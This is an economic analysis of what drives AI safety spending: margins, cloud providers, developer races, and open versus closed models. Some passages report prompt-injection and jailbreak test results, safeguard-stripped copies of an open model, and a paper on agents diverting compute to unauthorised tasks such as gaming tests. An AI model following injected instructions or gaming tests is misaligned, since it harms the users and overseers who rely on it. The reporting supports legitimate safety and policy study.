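When a model earns little, its developer has less reason to pay for safety work that customers reward. A cloud provider that profits from running the model may pay for some of it instead. Neither company has much commercial reason to pay for safety that mainly protects people who aren't its customers, and a higher margin does little to change that. High profits also have a drawback, because they give developers more reason to race each other.

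### A small model of safety spending

Because most model-level safety work is a first-copy cost, somebody has to recover it from later sales or bear it as a loss.

This illustration uses invented numbers. A developer spends *x* on safety, which adds 2*k*√*x* to its sales and cuts the expected harm from its model by 2*h*√*x*. Here *k* is how strongly buyers respond to safety, and *h* is how well the work prevents harm. The square roots mean that the developer must spend four times as much to get twice the effect. It earns a margin *m* on each sale and pays *L* in fines or compensation for each unit of harm. Its gain from safety work, after paying for it, is

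2(*mk* + *Lh*)√*x* − *x*

One more unit of spending brings in (*mk* + *Lh*)/√*x*. The developer should keep spending until that falls to 1, which happens at

*x* = (*mk* + *Lh*)²

Suppose that *k* is 1 and the developer has no liability. At a margin of 10, it spends 100 on safety and gains 20 sales, which bring in 200. If the margin falls to 2, those 20 sales bring in only 40, so spending 100 would lose money. The developer now does best by spending 4, so a fivefold fall in the margin cuts safety spending by a factor of 25.

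A cheaper model also has more users, so making it safer may win more sales than before. If *k* doubled, the low-margin developer would spend 16 on safety. To bring spending back to 100, *k* would have to rise fivefold. Such a rise is unlikely in the short run, because a fivefold fall in the margin lowers the price at most fivefold, and with an elasticity of demand below one, use would rise less than fivefold.

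The table shows how the result changes with buyers' response and with liability. In every row, *h* is 1.

| Margin (*m*) | Buyers' response (*k*) | Liability (*L*) | Best spending | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

### Safety that buyers reward and safety that they don't

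Businesses want a model that doesn't make things up, delete their files or obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. They will pay more for such a model or choose it over a competitor's, so *k* is well above zero and the developer's margin matters a great deal.

Other safety work mainly protects people other than the customer. A customer gains nothing when a model refuses to help somebody else plan an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victim but not the developer. It adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. For this kind of work, *k* is close to zero. A developer without liability therefore spends nothing whether its margin is 10 or 2, and a developer with liability spends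 the same amount at either margin.

Sometimes *k* is negative, because safeguards that protect strangers can annoy customers. For example, a security researcher may stop using a model that keeps refusing legitimate questions about hacking. When *k* is negative, a developer with a higher margin spends less on safety, because it loses more profit with each customer it drives away (see the last two rows of the table).

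Many kinds of safety work protect both customers and strangers. Making an AI agent resist manipulation protects its owner's data and also makes it harder for a criminal to use the agent against someone else. In the first two rows of the table, the developer has no liability and cares only about sales, but it still prevents 20 units of harm before its margin falls. The lower margin cuts that to 4. Low margins therefore hurt strangers mainly when strangers' protection is a by-product of something customers pay for.

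*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models an economy in which firms give computing power to AI agents that may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. Diversion wastes the owner's money, so the owner has a reason to prevent it. But it also raises the risk of a loss to the whole economy. Each investor treats that risk as fixed because one firm's agents barely change it. Pinter finds that people could be better off if all firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to checking their agents, but no firm has enough reason to do so alone.

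Buyers can only reward safety that they can see. Qian and colleagues point out that customers find the quality of AI products hard to judge, and cite DoNotPay, which advertised the "world's first robot lawyer" but, according to US regulators, could not deliver it. If customers can't tell a safe model from one that is only advertised as safe, *k* is small even for safety they want. Public testing could raise *k*, which might increase safety spending as much as a higher margin would.

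The formula leaves out developers who spend money on safety because they think it is right. Such a developer might want to spend 100 on safety even if no buyer cared, but it still needs the money. If it sells 50 units at a margin of 10, it takes in 500 and can afford the work. At a margin of 2 it takes in 100, and the safety work would leave nothing for training the model. This need for funds is a better argument for high margins than the incentive to win customers, at least for safety that protects strangers, but it depends on the developer choosing to spend its profits on safety.

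### How a powerful cloud can discourage its suppliers

A cloud provider that wants cheap models might push down the profits of the developers who supply them. Farrell and Katz describe a "price squeeze" that has this effect and can weaken the developers' reason to improve their products. Farrell and Katz studied research and product quality in general, but their argument also applies to any safety work that customers value.

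Suppose one cloud has a monopoly on computing and several independent developers sell models to run on it. If the cloud sets its price first, it can charge almost everything customers would pay for the best model and the computing together. The best developer then has to sell its model for barely more than it costs to supply, and can't recover what it spent improving the model. Developers who expect this don't invest, so Farrell and Katz conclude that the prospect of such a squeeze "destroys independent innovation".

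The cloud may lose from this too, because it ends up with worse models to run than it would like. It would do better if it could promise in advance to leave developers a fair profit, but Farrell and Katz assume such a promise would be too hard to enforce. Their result is this stark only because customers in the basic version buy the same quantity at any price up to a limit. If customers buy less as the price rises, the cloud loses sales by squeezing developers too hard, so the developer keeps some of its profit.

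A cloud can also squeeze developers' profits by investing in its own model. In Farrell and Katz's example, two suppliers each try to produce an improvement worth 1. With one choice of the example's cost formula, a supplier must spend *r*² to succeed with probability *r*. A supplier profits only if it succeeds and its competitor fails, because competition between two equally good products would eliminate the profit.

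If both suppliers are independent, each aims for a one-in-three chance of success and spends 0.11. If the monopolist takes over one of them, the monopolist aims for a one-in-two chance, because a second successful product lets it push down the other supplier's price. The remaining independent supplier expects to profit less often, so it aims for a one-in-four chance and spends 0.06, 44 percent less than before.

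But the probability that at least one of the two firms succeeds rises from 56 percent to 62.5 percent. The independent supplier does less research and the monopolist does more. The only loss is that they spend too much duplicating each other's work, which lowers the total benefit, after research costs, by about 6 percent. If the same applied to safety, independent developers would do less work on it, but customers might not end up with less safe models.

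In Farrell and Katz's model, as in the "one monopoly profit" theory, a monopolist has no reason to exclude independent suppliers, and it usually has a reason to help them. Real cloud providers are also not monopolies. Anthropic sells its models through competing clouds and makes more than half of its sales outside their marketplaces, so no single cloud can take all of its profit. The pessimistic argument is strongest for a small developer that depends on one cloud to reach its customers.

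### When the cloud pays for the work itself

A cloud with a high margin on computing can profit from making a model safer even if the model is free. Suppose it earns a margin *M* on computing and hosts a share *s* of all the model's use. Safety work that adds 2*k*√*x* to total use adds *s* times that to the cloud's own sales, so the cloud's best spending is

*x* = (*sMk* + *Lh*)²

With a margin of 10, a share of 30 percent, a *k* of 1 and no liability, the cloud provider spends 9 on safety. A developer with a margin of 2 would spend 4, and one with a margin of 10 would spend 100. The cloud provider needs a share of at least 20 percent to spend as much as the low-margin developer.

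Having more clouds host the model doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. If three clouds each host 30 percent of the model's use, each wants total spending to be 9. Once one cloud spends that much, the others have no reason to add more, so the total stays at 9. If the three agreed to share the cost, they would together want to spend 81. Joint funding could therefore matter much more than persuading any one cloud to be generous.

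A cloud provider can also raise its share of a model's use by restricting other hosts, as Amazon does with Ergo. If the restriction raised Amazon's share of Ergo's use from 30 percent to 90 percent in this example, its best spending on safety would rise from 9 to 81. The restriction makes Ergo less of a commodity, but it also gives Amazon more reason to pay for Ergo's safety. Nvidia may have a similar incentive without restricting anyone, because it earns money on many of the machines that run open models, whoever owns them.

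A cloud that sells many models depends less on each one, because it keeps the customers who switch between them. If half of the extra use that safety brought to a model came from other models on the same cloud, *k* would effectively fall to 0.5 for that cloud, and its best safety spending would fall from 9 to 2.25. It would have more reason to pay for platform-level safeguards, which can cover every model it hosts.

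None of this helps much with harm to strangers. The cloud provider's margin, like the developer's, is multiplied by *k*, so it has no effect when *k* is zero.

### Can the companies that adapt a model make up the difference?

Many companies adapt a general-purpose model before selling it to the public, and they can do safety work too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes how a developer and an adapter divide this work. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the adapter decides how much safety to add. Each pays for its own improvement, at a cost that rises with the square of that improvement. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, so the analysis covers only safety that buyers will pay for.

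In the simplest version, one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and both companies are equally good at the work. If the developer's share of the revenue is δ, it raises safety to δ/2, and the adapter adds (1 − δ)/2. The final level is one half however they split the revenue. If commoditization cut the developer's share from 50 percent to 10 percent, the developer would contribute much less safety, and the adapter would make up the whole difference.

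The same level of safety now costs 64 percent more, because costs rise with the square of the effort and one company does nearly all the work. The developer may also be better at the work, because it can fix a problem once for all its adapters. If safety cost the developer half as much as it cost the adapter, the same fall in the developer's share would lower the final level of safety from 0.75 to 0.55.

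*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between the companies that adapt a model. In the paper's example, several travel agencies use the same model to answer customers, and it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each agency can train the model on its own data to prevent this. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

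The developer may still spend too little, because its work benefits every agency but it earns only the fees it can negotiate. A developer with many close competitors would presumably negotiate lower fees. Tsoy's model covers everyday mistakes that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

A developer that gives its model away may get no direct revenue from it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a fully open release earns the developer only a better reputation, while whoever adapts the model pays to run it. In this analysis, the developer tends to keep a model closed when it is already good enough to earn substantial fees. Unless a complement such as computing brings in money, the developer's spending on an open model's safety depends on how much it values its reputation.

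#### When a weak rule makes things worse

Laufer and colleagues show that a weak legal minimum for adapters can lower safety, even though such a rule might seem to make up for a developer that does too little. In their simple example, the final safety level is 0.50 without any rule. Suppose a regulator requires adapters to reach 0.49, which they already exceed, and the two companies split revenue equally. The developer stops doing safety work because it knows the adapter must reach 0.49 anyway. The adapter then does all the safety work and stops at the minimum, so the final level falls to 0.49.

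The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, while the adapter's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. The adapter accepts this because a tiny profit is better than leaving the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. A developer whose model is a commodity can therefore exploit a narrower range of weak rules, although it was already doing little safety work.

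Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both would like to agree to this without a regulator, but the developer couldn't rely on the agreement, because the adapter would profit by stopping early once the developer had done its part.

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum for either developers or adapters raises safety spending, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Because two reasonable sets of assumptions give opposite answers, the possibility of backfiring is a poor argument against having a rule, though it is a risk to check for when designing one.

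### High profits also give developers more to race for

So far, higher margins have mostly meant more safety work. The opposite argument is that developers will take risks to build the best model first if it would be very profitable.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this argument a simple mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

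A team that wins safely gets 1. If another team does so, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled it is, each chooses a safety level of

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it does win, and at this level the two effects balance.

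When there are two teams, and μ and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If *e* falls to one half, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams still face a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues had hostility between teams in mind, but money can have the same effect. If only the winner gets rich, losing is much worse than winning and *e* is high. If models earn little no matter who makes them, *e* is lower and teams can be more careful, so cheap models would make the race safer. But open models also make it easier for new teams to join, and the formula depends on *e* multiplied by the number of teams, *n*. If lower earnings halve *e* while *n* doubles, the danger stays the same.

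The risk also depends on what teams know about their skill. In the two-team case with an *e* of 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own skill, and stays at two thirds if each also knows the other's. A team that finds it has a close competitor has more reason to cut corners. But teams may also discover that they are far apart and compete less, so *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, found that such knowledge can either raise or lower the danger. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If customers can easily switch between similar models, a small lead should be worth less.

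#### How much of the racing is for the prize?

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models three laboratories that each decide how much of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Gan assumes that the laboratories will finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because these figures are inputs, the calculation can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

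The laboratories move faster than they would if they chose a common speed, because each wants the commercial prize for leading and ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for the others.

| Situation | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Arrival date matters half as much for the prize | 29 months | 49% |
| Arrival date doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
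| Laboratories choose a common speed | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's formula, halving the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain has the same effect on racing as halving the importance of the arrival date. A large fall in the profits from leading could therefore slow the race considerably. The prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference in danger between racing and a common speed if it is the first force you remove, but 39 percent if it is the second.

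Open publication would help even more under ideal conditions. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research, so they would all slow to the common speed. Real open releases fall far short of these conditions. Gan notes that publishing late preserves a head start and that laboratories keep some research private. When Meta published Muse Spark but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder private, it gave up little of the advantage it was racing for.

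Gan's model also covers only half of the choice between high and low profits. It fixes safety work at 5 percent of computing and leaves out income from customers, so higher profits cannot fund more safety work. The spending illustration includes that funding but leaves out competition between developers. For everyday reliability, which customers reward, the loss of funding is probably the larger effect of cheap models. Catastrophes mostly hurt people other than the buyer, so profit margins gave developers little incentive to prevent them in the first place, and a smaller prize for winning the race could do more good than the lost profit does harm. That would not hold if the developers most likely to win would have voluntarily spent those profits on safety.

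A smaller prize would also help with what *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the "suicide region", where firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money by doing so. The paper proposes making the winner share its profits with the losing laboratories and holding firms liable for harm. Cheap models would also leave the winner with less, but the gains would go to customers and cloud providers instead.

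Some firms may slow down even if the prize stays the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms. If AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, they risk a disaster that would end both their businesses. When the firms are equally advanced and only slightly past that safe level, both pause until safety research catches up. If both are far past it, they race. The danger rises more slowly the further ahead AI gets, so continuing adds less risk at that point.

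Firms that have fallen behind may be the most dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. Their choices also depended on their opponent's last move. A developer could end up in a similar position if a cloud provider cuts into its profits, leaving it with less money and more reason to take risks.

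### Does more money for safety make AI safer?

Paying for safety work may achieve less than expected, because a developer can use the improvement to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer. Developers could keep their systems as they are and enjoy the extra safety, or build more capable systems that are about as dangerous as the old ones. Competition pushes them towards the second choice and can cancel the whole benefit. However, a developer already building the most capable system it can has no way to use the improvement except to be safer.

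In Gan's calculations, the benefit shrinks but doesn't disappear. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent.

The price of computing, which cloud providers control, could also affect safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing and divide it between capability and safety. Cheaper computing lets them do more of both. Whether the result is safer depends on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. In one case, quadrupling the computing for both purposes doubles capability. If doubling capability makes a given level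 of safety twice as hard to reach, the extra safety work and the added difficulty cancel out. If it makes that level four times as hard to reach, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half.

If capable systems are that hard to make safe, a cloud provider that charges more for computing makes the race less dangerous, whatever its reasons. The commoditize strategy can have this effect because a cheap model lets the provider raise its price for computing. But higher computing prices make the race more dangerous if safety is easy to maintain, or if customers will buy only safe systems, as Jensen and colleagues expect with self-driving cars.

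Clouds also give particular developers favourable deals. Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount on computing for one developer can make disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race. A very large discount has the opposite effect, because the favoured developer gets too far ahead for competitors to catch up and can spend its cheap computing on safety. A cloud that wanted this outcome would have to make one developer dominant, which is the opposite of commoditizing models.

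## Do cheap and open models get less safety work?

Several developers of open models do less safety work than the leading developers of closed ones, but low earnings may not be the reason. Before OpenAI gave away its gpt-oss models, it put them through a worst-case test it had designed for open weights. xAI kept its best models closed, yet in 2026 it scored lower on safety than two Chinese companies that release many of theirs openly.

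Comparing an open model with a closed one from the same company is fairer than comparing models from different companies, because the same management oversees both and mostly the same laws apply to them.

### Amazon's Nova and Ergo

Amazon has published a good deal about the safety of its closed Nova models. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, issued for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, covers severe risks that grow as models become more capable: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. If a model crosses the threshold for any of these risks, Amazon must add extra safeguards or pause the release.

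Amazon has tested a cheaper model for safety, not only its most expensive ones. It first reported results under its Frontier Model Safety Framework for Nova Premier, then its most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model meant for cheaper everyday use. AWS (2025) also published a service card describing Nova 2 Lite's intended uses, and Amazon published a technical report and model card for the whole Nova 2 family. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says that specialist firms and academics help it look for weaknesses in its frontier models, including weaknesses related to weapons.

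Ergo has model cards on Hugging Face and in Bedrock's documentation. It also has built-in safeguards of some kind, since its licence forbids users to bypass them deliberately. Amazon's announcement reports results from twelve tests, all of which measure ability. One of them, FrontierML, tests machine learning, which is close to the framework's third area. Ergo scored 24.5 on it, compared with 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 57.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that the framework's checks matter for Ergo, although the test doesn't measure danger.

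It is too early to compare the two records, because Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2 Lite came out the month after the model went on sale, and Ergo has not been out for as long as that. But a delay matters more for an open model. If Amazon finds a problem in Nova, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, whereas it can't recall copies of Ergo.

Amazon leaves some testing to the companies that adapt Ergo. Cornelißen reports that Amazon has not designed or tested Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so anyone who builds such a product bears the risk. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and a notice to users. The seller of a closed model could set the same conditions, so they are not evidence of neglect.

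### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight release in years for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August with a model card and a research paper by Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

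OpenAI researchers assumed that somebody would try to make gpt-oss dangerous, so they tried first, training versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. They added at most slightly to what someone could already do in biology with existing open models. Outside experts reviewed the method.

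OpenAI released its closed flagship model, GPT-5, two days after gpt-oss. It reported 5,000 hours of attempts to make GPT-5 misbehave, with help from American and British government institutes. As a precaution, it treated the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and added monitoring of conversations and accounts. OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies of gpt-oss this way, which is one reason gpt-oss needed a different test.

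OpenAI earned nothing directly from the gpt-oss weights, so its safety work on them counts against the claim that developers neglect the safety of models they can't sell. But OpenAI had a reputation to protect, and it could pay for the work out of other income, unlike a developer that sells only cheap models.

If developers use this test for later releases, measuring only how much each model adds to existing open models, they can find a small difference every time, even if open models become far more dangerous over several years. The result is also weak evidence about Ergo or Kimi K3, which are much larger and came out more than a year later.

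### Google and Meta

Google released the open Gemma 3 and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro within two weeks of each other in March 2025. Gemma 3 came with a technical report that included a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google concluded that the model had little of this knowledge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card for about three weeks, and politicians and researchers criticised Google for the delay. Google did test the model more thoroughly, under a framework that covers weapons, hacking, AI research and deception. Google reported that the model reached none of the framework's critical levels, although its hacking ability was high enough to trigger an early warning.

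The open model, Gemma 3, therefore got quicker documentation, while the closed model, Gemini, got deeper tests. Gemini was most likely tested more deeply because it was much more capable. Gemma 3 was small enough to run on a single chip, and a weaker model needs fewer tests for dangerous abilities, regardless of how much revenue it brings in.

Meta offers the clearest comparison in principle, because Muse Spark 1.2 was closed before Meta published its weights as Muse Spark Open. The model's abilities had not changed, so any safety work Meta added for the open release would show how openness affects safety work.

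Meta's safety practices had improved by the time it began closing its best models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, moved Meta from sixth place to fourth. It credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to report flaws, including some relevant to catastrophic risks. The Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, after Meta released the closed Muse Spark but before it released the open one. Closing its models may have made Meta more careful, but legal deadlines were also approaching in the United States and Europe, and other companies were publishing fuller frameworks.

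### What open release does to safeguards

Safeguards built into a model can be weak protection once its weights are public. Cornelißen reported on 2 December, the day after Ergo's release, that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already on Hugging Face. Using them breaks Amazon's licence, but that is unlikely to deter people who want to misuse a model.

Some of Amazon's safety work remains useful despite these copies. Ordinary businesses have no reason to remove training that stops a model from deleting files or inventing facts. Ergo is also too large for most individuals to run an altered copy at home. And a model that no longer refuses a request may still be unable to fulfil it, so the danger of an altered copy is limited by the model's abilities.

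The loss is mainly in work that prevents deliberate misuse. In the earlier formula for safety spending, if customers don't care about this kind of work and the developer pays 3 for each unit of harm, the developer spends 9 and prevents 6 units of harm. If four-fifths of the people who would misuse the model switch to altered copies, the same work prevents only a fifth as much harm. The developer's best spending then falls to 0.36, whatever its margin, and it prevents only 0.24 units of harm.

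The same safety work does more for a closed model than for an open one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined. But its experts needed about 10 minutes to do this for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The developer of a closed model can keep increasing that time with each update. The safeguards built into an open model's weights are fixed on the day of release, and anyone can work on those weights for as long as they like.

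### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, an approach that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which CoreWeave had helped to fund.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with material related to biological threats filtered out. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

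Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, so even a developer with thin margins could afford it. OpenAI had also filtered some weapons-related material from the data for gpt-oss. If filtering works as well for large models, safeguards that survive open release may depend less on how much a model earns than on whether its developer plans for them before training.

That condition may not hold for Ergo, which has about 160 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Larger models may be able to work out more of what was filtered out. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because much of the knowledge it requires is ordinary programming knowledge. Amazon sells Ergo mainly as a programming model, so it could not remove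 that knowledge without damaging the product.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison between developers is the Future of Life Institute's Index. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Scores use the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for three of the six areas. "Risk assessment" includes testing for dangerous abilities, and "current harms" includes how models perform on safety tests.

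| Company | Best models in June 2026 | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | Open | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed flagship, smaller open models | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
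| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Mostly open | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five companies whose best models were closed scored 1.78 on average, compared with 0.56 for the three that mostly published theirs. But scores varied widely within the closed group. xAI scored less than a quarter as much as Anthropic, and lower than Z.ai.

The gap also depends on the kind of safety. Z.ai and Alibaba were only slightly behind OpenAI and Google on current harms, and ahead of Meta. Both failed on risk assessment, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Low margins don't explain this pattern well, because they should reduce work on everyday reliability more than they reduce testing for catastrophic misuse. The leading closed developers probably do more of this testing for other reasons, such as more capable models, more money, stronger convictions or pressure from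 governments.

High earnings have not made the leading companies dependable either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to a dangerous level. Some made their promises depend on what competitors did. If the racing argument is right, we should expect this from companies with a valuable lead to protect. None of the nine companies the institute graded got above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, and six got an F.

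The Index doesn't show whether cloud providers neglect the models they make cheap, because it did not grade Amazon or Microsoft. It also did not grade Moonshot, and its evidence predates Kimi K3 and Ergo. The panel members chose their own weights for the indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. They combine technical testing with governance and transparency, and one of the Institute's 2025 editions had an indicator for protecting safeguards against further training, which open models can hardly meet.

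### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

CAISI tested how AI agents respond to malicious instructions they encounter while doing a task for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models it tested. CAISI also tested how the models respond to openly malicious requests combined with a common trick for getting around safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

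The difference is too large to be measurement error. The first result is surprising if developers work on what their customers value, because a business that uses an agent wants it to ignore attackers. Either DeepSeek's customers did not notice the weakness, or they accepted it in return for a low price, or DeepSeek did not yet know how to fix it.

CAISI's results are weak evidence about the effect of price itself. The agency found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, so the American models in the comparison were not all expensive, and one of them, gpt-oss, was open. CAISI is also an American agency comparing American models with Chinese competitors, and it presented the results as a warning against relying on the Chinese models, although that does not make its measurements wrong.

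It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results leave out any filters on DeepSeek's service. That is the right test for an open model, but customers of DeepSeek's own service may get safer answers. DeepSeek's researchers reported a similar difference in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1. They rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when they added their own risk controls, which don't come with the downloaded weights.

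CAISI also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the best American ones. That model came two generations of large models before K3.1, so the evaluation is a poor guide to Moonshot's safety work now.

### Other reasons for the gap

Four differences between developers could produce a gap in safety work even if earnings had no effect.

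**Distance from the frontier.** Developers test their most capable models hardest, and those are usually closed and expensive. Comparing an open model with older closed models of similar ability partly corrects for this. For Ergo, OpenAI's safety work on GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison than its work on GPT-6 Astra. The correction will matter less if open models keep catching up. Gillin quotes David DeSanto, who runs the software company Anaconda, as saying they are now "really, really close on quality".

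**National law.** The Future of Life Institute says the grades of Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. None of the three had published a full safety framework. But law can't explain why DeepSeek scored about half as much as the other two under the same laws, or why Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI safety more than most places.

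**Size.** Large companies can afford specialist safety teams, but many don't build them. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai but scored almost exactly the same. Alibaba is unlikely to have skipped publishing a safety framework for lack of money, given how much it was willing to lose on AI.

A company may test a model carefully without telling anyone, or publish long documents about shallow tests. Ten of the Index's 37 indicators concern information sharing. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* also scores Amazon item by item on what it discloses about Nova, and gives it credit, for example, for explaining how it obtains training data. Companies earn this kind of credit by describing their work, which is useful to outsiders but does not show how much work they did.

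Openness and low earnings are separate. Microsoft's MAI Code 2 is cheap but closed, and a developer may charge a low price and still earn a good margin if its model is efficient to run. A study that compares "cheap open models" with "expensive closed ones" varies price, margin and openness at once.

### What it would take to isolate the effect of low margins

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of low margins on safety work. To do that, a study would need a change in a developer's margin that was unrelated to its model's abilities, its licence or the law. It would also need figures for the staff time, computing and outside testing used for safety work, which companies rarely publish for individual models.

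A competitor's free release could provide such a change if it affected one of a company's products much more than another. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours a month on the safety of a programming model and the same on a speech model. A competitor then publishes a free programming model, and the company has to halve the margin on its own programming model. If safety work falls to 700 hours on the programming model and 900 on the speech model, the best estimate of the effect is a loss of 200 hours, because the company would probably have cut the other 100 anyway.

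Even this design is flawed, because the competitor's release also moves the company's programming model further from the frontier and might push the company to race faster. Researchers would need many such releases, including some that cut prices without matching the company's best model.

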